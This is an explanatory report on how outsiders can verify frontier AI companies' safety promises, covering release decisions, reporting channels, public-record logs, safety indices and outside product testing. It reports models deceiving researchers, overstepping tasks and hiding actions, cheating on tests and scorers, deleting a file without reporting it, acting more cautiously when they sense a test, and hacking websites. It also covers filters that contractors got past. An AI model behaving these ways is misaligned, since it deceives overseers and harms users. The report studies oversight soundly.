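On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on the decision. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers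 and went beyond its assigned tasks.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, gave more specific reasons. According to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026), she said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported the actions it had taken.

Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had announced the decision and that a named official had explained it, and they could look for signs that the company had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none of the titles mentioned Astra. One post was a system card addendum for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the site also promoted GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI had held back one model and not the whole 6.1 series.

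The public statements didn't include the model's scores or the score it would have needed. They also didn't make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against release, whether leadership had overruled anyone, or when the board's committee heard about the problem. Outsiders couldn't rule out that cost or competition was also a factor. They also couldn't tell whether staff kept using the model inside the company, where a model that exceeds its authority and hides what it did could still cause harm.

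A cancelled release tends to leave less public evidence than an approved one. OpenAI's promise to publish test results and reasons applies to major deployments, so a model it never deploys doesn't need a system card. A checker could ask for the two test results and the dated recommendation. They could also look in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, for the same two evaluations and any explanation of what score is good enough.

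Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a model it expected to be much better, which is stronger evidence that someone there can stop a release than anything in its framework. The decision also fits the 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But GPT-6.1 Astra had bad test results, whereas GPT-4o's looked good and only the testers' impressions pointed to a problem. The later case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now delay a model with good scores because experienced testers felt uneasy about it.

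### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees are often the only people who know that a company skipped a step, so it matters to outsiders whether staff can report a breach safely, even if outsiders never see the report.

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between recipients, who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The choice matters because the officer also approves releases and interprets the policy, so an employee may be questioning the officer's own decision. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

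Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document its findings, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but says only that it "may" tell the public. Anthropic could therefore follow the whole process for a serious breach without outsiders ever hearing about it.

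The channel is also narrow. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic's reporting policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI did its analysis. Some outsiders, including research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, can apparently use the channel too. In a March 2026 update, Anthropic added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help someone who has noticed a missing approval but isn't sure the policy required one.

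OpenAI lets any employee report possible violations of its Preparedness Framework under a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and promises to track and investigate the reports. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't promise in the framework to give the board regular figures. Microsoft's framework refers to the company's existing reporting channels, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such channels in Google DeepMind's or Meta's framework, though either company may have them elsewhere. xAI's framework mentions that employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

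Departing staff may know just as much, but a contract can keep them quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked people leaving the company to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and to let anyone who signs a non-disparagement agreement disclose that it exists. Outsiders can check this by asking former employees whether they signed anything that limits what they can say.

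Protection from retaliation is harder to verify. A company that wants to punish someone can give another reason for a poor performance review or a lost promotion, and an outsider may not be able to tell which reason was real. Outsiders can learn something by asking what happened to people who made reports, such as whether they were still at the company a year later, but there will usually be too few cases to prove anything.

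An internal channel also creates documents that a reviewer can request, including the original reports, the findings, and the updates to the board. The number of reports is hard to interpret alone, since a year without any could mean that nobody saw a breach or that nobody trusted the channel. Interviews can help show which. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, provides for discussions with employees as part of a pilot in which outside organisations work inside the company.

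### Signs that a sign-off is only formal

A company can have a complete set of signatures even though nobody seriously considered stopping the release. A checker with access to records or staff should look for the following signs:

- The approval is dated after the launch, or after the company had promised customers a launch date.
- The approver received the file too late to read it, like Larkfield's head of safety with her twenty minutes.
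- The record contains a conclusion but no reasons, or leaves out objections that staff remember making.
- The tests covered an earlier version of the model or its filters than the one the company released.
- The approver set conditions, such as a further test within a month, and nobody checked whether the company met them.
- The company can name a committee but not the people who attended or the person who accepted the remaining risk.
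- The reviewers have never delayed a release, asked for more tests or required a change.

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A review group may never refuse a release because product teams fix problems before they ask for approval. If so, earlier drafts and test results should show the fixes. A short meeting may follow weeks of careful reading. A signature dated after the launch is harder to explain, but the approver may have agreed in a call beforehand and signed the form later. If so, there should be a calendar entry or a message from before the launch.

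Outsiders can also ask about the last release the company delayed or changed for safety reasons. Staff should be able to say who raised the concern, who wanted to go ahead anyway, and what changed the decision.

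## Comparing promises with the public record

Outsiders can catch some broken promises without testing a product or talking to anyone at the company. They take a promise with a date or a trigger, such as a report due with each major release, and look for the document that should exist if the company kept its promise. That document may be a system card, a risk report, a changelog or an incident notice. The method works well for promises to publish something, but badly for promises to do something out of public view.

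### Keeping a log

For each promise, a checker should record the exact wording, the version of the standard in force at the time, the event that made the promise fall due, and the date the matching document appeared. The checker can then mark the promise as kept, late, missing or not shown. "Missing" means the company promised to publish something and hasn't. "Not shown" means the company promised to do something but has published no good evidence that it did, and never said it would publish any.

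The checker should also save a copy of each document on the day it comes out, because companies edit documents after publishing them. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. According to the card's changelog, the company removed a quotation that came from a different model and updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report. These corrections are small, and Anthropic listed them, but if a company changes a card without listing the changes, only someone with the earlier copy can prove it.

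Some companies do part of this comparison themselves. Anthropic has a page that lists its safety practices alongside the related voluntary commitments. One entry is its certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The page saves time, but the company chooses what goes on it, and a certificate for a management system doesn't show that a particular release came with a report.

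### Google's late model card

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new release within the scope of the commitments, including the safety tests it had run. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card, and anyone who looked for the card could see that it was missing.

When TechCrunch asked about the missing card in early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said the release was experimental and Google wanted feedback before a general launch. She said Google would publish the card at the general launch and had already tested the model's safety. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page card. Critics complained that it gave few safety results and didn't mention Google's own Frontier Safety Framework. Google later added more detail,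 but in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused it in an open letter of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those.

Nobody disputes the dates, so the case depends on what counts as a release. Within a week of the launch, Google had opened the model to all Gemini app users, including those who paid nothing, which is hard to distinguish from a public release. Google's better defence is that the White House text sets no deadline. But the report is supposed to tell users about a model's limits, and people used this model for three weeks without one, so "late" is a fair entry. The accusation about Seoul is weaker because the transparency commitments made there are more general. A late card also doesn't prove that the tests were late, though outsiders had only Doshi's word on whether they were.

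Other cases from the same year depend on what the promise covered. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House commitments had two versions. The July 2023 text, which OpenAI and Google signed, covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The September text, for companies that joined later, covered models more powerful than the company's own best. If GPT-4.1 was less capable than the leading models, the July text didn't require OpenAI to publish a report on it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later, on 20 August. It had never signed the White House commitments, so a checker would have to find another promise before calling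 the card late.

A log with some of these cases might look like this in March 2026, with the last row showing the limits of the method.

| Promise | What made it due | Public record | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023: report on each significant release in scope | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Model card on 16 April | Late, though Google disagrees |
| The same | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card | Missing, if the model was in scope |
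| Anthropic: Risk Report every three to six months | First report, February 2026 | Next report not yet due | Nothing to enter until late August |
| Anthropic: filters against known biological weapons | In use since May 2025 | The company's own descriptions | Not shown |

### The White House commitments: 480 judgements

Wang and colleagues compared all eight White House commitments with the publications of all 16 companies that had signed them by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and made 480 judgements in total. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

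Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, so two people applying the same rules to the same evidence can reach different results.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but even OpenAI lost points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses.

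The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which averaged 34%, with eight companies scoring zero. That result is more surprising, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has good reason to advertise it.

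Some individual results were also poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI and its limits.

A high score can mislead as well. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Those partnerships met the study's criteria, but they were little evidence of how Meta's chatbots treated children, as the leaked rules on romantic conversations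 showed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. It used model cards, research papers and test results, and surveyed the companies on subjects that public documents cover poorly, such as whistleblowing and internal use of their models.

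Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, and Sneha Revanur, who leads a campaign group for AI regulation. The panel judged companies against absolute standards, and each member decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the averages and the evidence but not the individual grades, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or were split between Bs and Ds.

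The table gives the overall results and the grades for risk assessment, the area that covers testing by the company and by outsiders.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
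| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The risk assessment grades cover tests that companies have carried out rather than promised, so they complement the scores that other researchers give to written frameworks. OpenAI narrowly led this area because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The index also credits Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. It recommends that Google DeepMind introduce independent audits, that Meta create a way to audit its safety framework, and that OpenAI adopt thresholds that outsiders can enforce.

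The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. Outsiders can confirm this kind of finding by comparing saved versions of the companies' frameworks. Other findings depend more on the panel's values. For example, the index grades companies on their strategy for preventing human extinction, and a company that thinks the danger is remote will do badly there. No company scored above a D+ in that area.

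### Whether silence should count as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point when they found no evidence that it had kept a promise, though they acknowledge that it might have done so privately. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may say little about how it protects its model weights because the details would help a thief, and it may not have the right to publish what it has shared with a government.

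They still think it is fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the companies made these promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. If companies got the benefit of the doubt when they disclosed nothing, they could raise their scores by publishing less. Security is also only a partial excuse for withholding information. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably do the same without helping an attacker.

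The scoring is less fair to companies when a promise doesn't fit their business. A company with no image or audio models got full marks for labelling the output of such models. But the researchers say the promise about weights is a poor fit for some signatories because they largely don't develop models, and a company that published nothing about its weights scored zero.

The AI Safety Index panel has more room to interpret a gap. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, and the index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Companies can still lose marks for staying silent, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company engaged with the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Answering may have helped them, or more careful companies may also be more willing to answer questions.

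It is fair to treat silence as failure when the company promised to publish something, or when a score claims only to measure disclosure. But the zeros on security don't show that 11 companies leave their weights unprotected. The checker should log those promises as "not shown" and can then ask each company for evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a set of commitments, what they did about each one. They also want companies to explain what they changed because of the promise, since a company can otherwise list things it was already doing.

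### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Outsiders know of the four lapses from the first year of the Responsible Scaling Policy only because Anthropic reported them. They would have needed the company's internal test dates to notice, for example, that the evaluations were three days late. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and said the extra three days had produced better evaluations.

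In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing or clarifying the policy. In the fourth, where testers had left out some basic techniques, it began to track such gaps. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance. Both conclusions may be right, but a checker should record whether a company responds to a lapse by changing its conduct or the rule. If it always changes the rule, its later record will show fewer lapses even if its conduct has not improved.

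In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a far larger lapse. The disclosure is easy to miss because it appears in what thezvi identifies as subsection 4.5.8.2.2 of a 186-page document. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with filters that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

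The cause was a software flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off the filters for this traffic. The flag also turned off logging, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, so reviewers never received the conversations the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. According to The Next Web, the Risk Report says that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the filters are meant to stop. A footnote adds that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

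The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outside tip led the company to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company may have discovered that the filters were missing while investigating the key, but that is a guess based on the timing.

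### How strong the finding of no misuse is

Anthropic looked for misuse by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations with content that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes someone would need weeks of repeated help to get much closer to a biological weapon.

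The argument about short conversations is reasonable, though thezvi objects that one exchange could be enough for someone stuck on a single step. The review of the red-teaming transcripts is weaker. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so someone with bad intentions could have hidden among them, and the footnote about getting hired refers to this kind of role. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model flagged, and one of the 378 was malicious, the staff had only about an 8% chance of picking it. The finding also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a harmful question. Anthropic's review is good evidence against widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence that no individual misused the models.

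### What outsiders could have seen

Before Anthropic's disclosure, anyone comparing its promises with the public record would have found nothing wrong. The filters had never been on for contractors, so nobody could have noticed a change. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the relevant risk as very low. The company now says the rating should have been low rather than very low, and that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

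That omission was the only public clue. A careful reader might have checked the February report for each group of people who use Anthropic's models and noticed that it didn't discuss the contractors. That would have justified asking the company about them, but it wouldn't have proved anything. The contractors had a better chance of noticing the problem, because some of them must have seen answers that the public filters would have blocked. But they had no particular reason to think the filters should apply to them.

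Access to the unredacted report would not have helped in February either, because Anthropic had left the platforms out of its analysis. Outside reviewers face this limit whenever they work only from a company's own report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August edition, is based only on Anthropic's report.

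Anthropic fixed the gap in April and told the public in August. The delay was within its schedule for Risk Reports, but for four months any log based on public documents was wrong. The company says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Readers know of at least one gap in the August report. Anthropic had a Claude model compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models' aims match the company's intentions. A checker can record that incident as withheld and ask for a summary, which the review suggested Anthropic could have published.

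Ranking companies by the number of lapses in such a log would be a mistake. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have had no such failures, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them. A company that investigates itself and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, which gives every company a reason to keep quiet.

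A company can disclose only the failures it finds. The Office of Representative Casar, a US congressman, made this point in a letter to Anthropic about tests in which the company's models had acted on real outside systems. The earliest incident happened in April 2026, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. So when one company publishes an incident notice, a checker should ask the others whether they have looked for the same fault and what they found.

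## Testing the released product from outside

An outsider with an ordinary account can test how a company's chatbot responds to a suicidal 15-year-old by sending a message such a user might write and reading the reply. Public documents can't show this, though they can show whether the company published a promised report. One reply proves little, because a chatbot may answer the same message well one time and badly the next. The tester needs an exact rule to check replies against, enough runs of the test, and notes that let someone else repeat the work.

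### Turning a clause into a test

The rule in Anthropic's constitution on emergency referrals and safety information suits this kind of test, but the tester has to decide what counts as a failure. One workable criterion is to pass a reply if it names an emergency number or crisis line that works in the user's country, or gives an instruction that would reduce the immediate danger, and to fail it otherwise, even if it is sympathetic. The tester should write the criterion down before seeing any replies, because it is tempting to relax it for one that nearly passes.

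A small ambiguity in the instructions can reverse a test's result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program after reading that the test would measure "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of five runs. In the first 20 runs, Astra may have broken the rule or read it differently from the tester, but its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

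The tester then writes scenarios, which are situations where the rule applies. One user might mention suicide outright in the first message, and another might hint at it after twenty messages about homework. The scenarios should also cover different languages. At Larkfield, the imaginary chatbot company, a single Welsh scenario could have exposed the hole in the filter. The set should also include cases where the protection isn't needed, such as a nurse asking about the symptoms of an overdose. Otherwise a chatbot that answered every message with a hotline number would get a perfect score. Testers without specialist support should leave out questions about weapons, because if the chatbot failed, they would have dangerous text to keep secure.

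Testers should record the date, the model's name, the country, the type of account, and settings such as memory. They should also record whether they used the app or the interface for software developers, since a company may apply different filters to each. They should start each run in a new conversation.

### How many runs a claim needs

If a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/*p* conversations without a failure. So after *n* conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

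| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Failures in 1.2 billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 20 | 59 | 60 million |
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 million |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.2 million |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 12,000 |

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so it could have 1.2 billion conversations in a week even if most of them used it only once. At that volume, a fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would occur 12,000 times a week. A tester who spent two minutes on each conversation would need 100 hours to support a claim that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and more than a year of testing around the clock to rule out a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000.

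A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Small tests can still be informative when the effect is large. Hoang's five clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but that is far below 20 out of 20.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeats of one scenario usually aren't. If a tester runs each scenario *m* times and results within a scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* runs provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 300 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 810 independent ones. If none fails, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is under 1 in 270. Adding scenarios would lower that bound more than adding repeats. The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test, and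 real users' conversations may be very different.

Comparing two products takes a different calculation. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one. With 80% power, the test will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each product then needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² runs.

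To tell a rate of 0.8% from one of 4.1%, that comes to roughly 340 runs for each product.

### Checking the grading and publishing the method

Few people can carefully read 3,000 conversations, so testers often ask another AI model to grade them. If this grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 500. If the grader also wrongly fails 1% of good replies, it will produce about 30 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real failures.

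People can remove the false alarms by reading every reply the grader marked as a failure. The US standards agency NIST did this when it searched old test records for cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, but it warned that the search could still have missed cases. Testers can estimate how often a grader misses failures by giving it transcripts that people have already identified as failures. If it catches all 59 of 59 transcripts, it probably misses fewer than one in 20 failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared its automated monitor with cases that people had identified by hand, and still presented its cheating rates as lower bounds.

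It is better to test without relying on judgement where possible. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains computing tasks with detectable loopholes, so software can establish whether an agent used one. Outsiders can do something similar with a consumer product by testing promises that have a visible result, such as an alert reaching a parent's phone.

Other people can judge a test only if they know how the testers ran it. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, says it discloses which evaluations it ran, the tools and settings it used, and its funding and other conflicts of interest. It lets developers review its reports before publication to identify confidential business information, but it keeps control of the analysis.

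Developers could train their models on any scenarios that testers publish, so testers have good reason to publish only some examples and keep the rest for later. They should also leave out any prompt that got past a safeguard and report it privately to the company.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, is an example of outside testing on a larger scale. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using,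 then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
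| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. If the total was close to 125, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated about once, and its true rate could be as high as 4%. A test of that size would find a significant difference between two models with true rates of 0.8% and 4.1% less than half the time. Gray Swan's own interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

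Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In 2024, OpenAI put Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, in charge of its board's safety committee. That connection matters because OpenAI's models came top. It doesn't show that the results are wrong, but outsiders can't simply rerun the tests because Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

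These rates don't show whether any of the companies met its own standard. Gray Swan's scenarios test for failings like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of 0.8% is some evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem. But OpenAI hasn't published the score it requires, so outsiders can't tell whether that rate passes. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% doesn't mean that it has reached one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which concern severe harm rather than everyday cheating.

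Gray Swan's misuse tests are closer to what the frontier frameworks cover. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If xAI's limit of one restricted request in 20 (5%) applied to such attacks, Astra would pass and Neon would fail. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has adopted that limit, though.

A cheating rate may not apply to other kinds of work either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Agents can also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so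 after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Customers who plan to run agents in teams should therefore test them that way.

### Testing with simulated teenagers

Researchers can't ethically ask real children in crisis to test a chatbot, so adults pose as teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT this way in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August. Once the institute's accounts had the new version, it sent the same prompts again from the same kinds of accounts. The two rounds included more than 4,000 prompts.

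ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that other results got worse. Where the institute's clinical reviewers had decided that a reply should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

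To detect a fall from 33% to 23% reliably, the institute would need about 310 replies in each round. That count includes only replies to the prompts that reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource, not replies to all 4,000 prompts. The comparison also doesn't prove that the teen version caused the fall. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the launch and the institute's report in October, so the change of model may explain some of it. The replies after the launch are still evidence of what teenagers were getting.

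To test OpenAI's age estimation, the institute's testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from the accounts they had registered as adults. The prompts mentioned topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. The sample size for this test is the number of accounts, not the number of prompts. If the testers had used ten accounts, for example, their result would be consistent with a system that recognises up to a quarter of teenagers who register as adults and write similar prompts for a week.

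The most disputed result is that new accounts triggered no alerts to parents. The testers received four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI blames the slow activation of parental controls, which it thinks affected most of the testing.

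A further test could distinguish between the two explanations. Testers could link several pairs of accounts and, for three weeks, use half for harmless conversations and half for sensitive ones. They would then send the same explicit message from all of them. If only the accounts with a sensitive history produced alerts, slow activation couldn't be the reason.

Adults may not write like teenagers, and a real teenager's conversations might contain clues that a script leaves out. OpenAI could help settle whether these differences matter by publishing how often alerts go out on real accounts and how often its reviewers later find that an alert should have gone out but didn't.

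### What can spoil a test

The product may change during testing. A tester who began in the week of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and finished the next week, would have mixed results from two different models. Testers can reduce this problem by sending a few fixed control messages every day and looking for sudden changes in the answers. They should also mix the order of scenarios, so that an update doesn't affect only one topic. Developers' interfaces sometimes offer a dated, fixed version of a model, but its answers may not match those in the app, and the company can still change the filters around it.

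If a company restricts an account after several worrying messages, later test runs on that account are no longer independent of the earlier ones, and the product will look safer than it is for a new user. Testers with an ordinary account also can't see how the product behaves for users whom the company treats differently, such as the contractors for whom Anthropic's biological filters were off.

A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by the research lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the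 user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

Testers can make scenarios look more natural by including typos and small talk. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants to go further and sample what a model does when nothing suggests it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Outsiders can't sample other people's private conversations anyway, so they have to rely on realistic scenarios. Even when a test is realistic, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on tests of this kind, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

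Account bans can distort results as well as interrupt testing. A company is most likely to ban the testers who send the most alarming messages, which leaves a data set of mild messages. Testers should report every ban, what they had sent before it, and how many planned runs they couldn't finish.

### Legal protection and bug bounties

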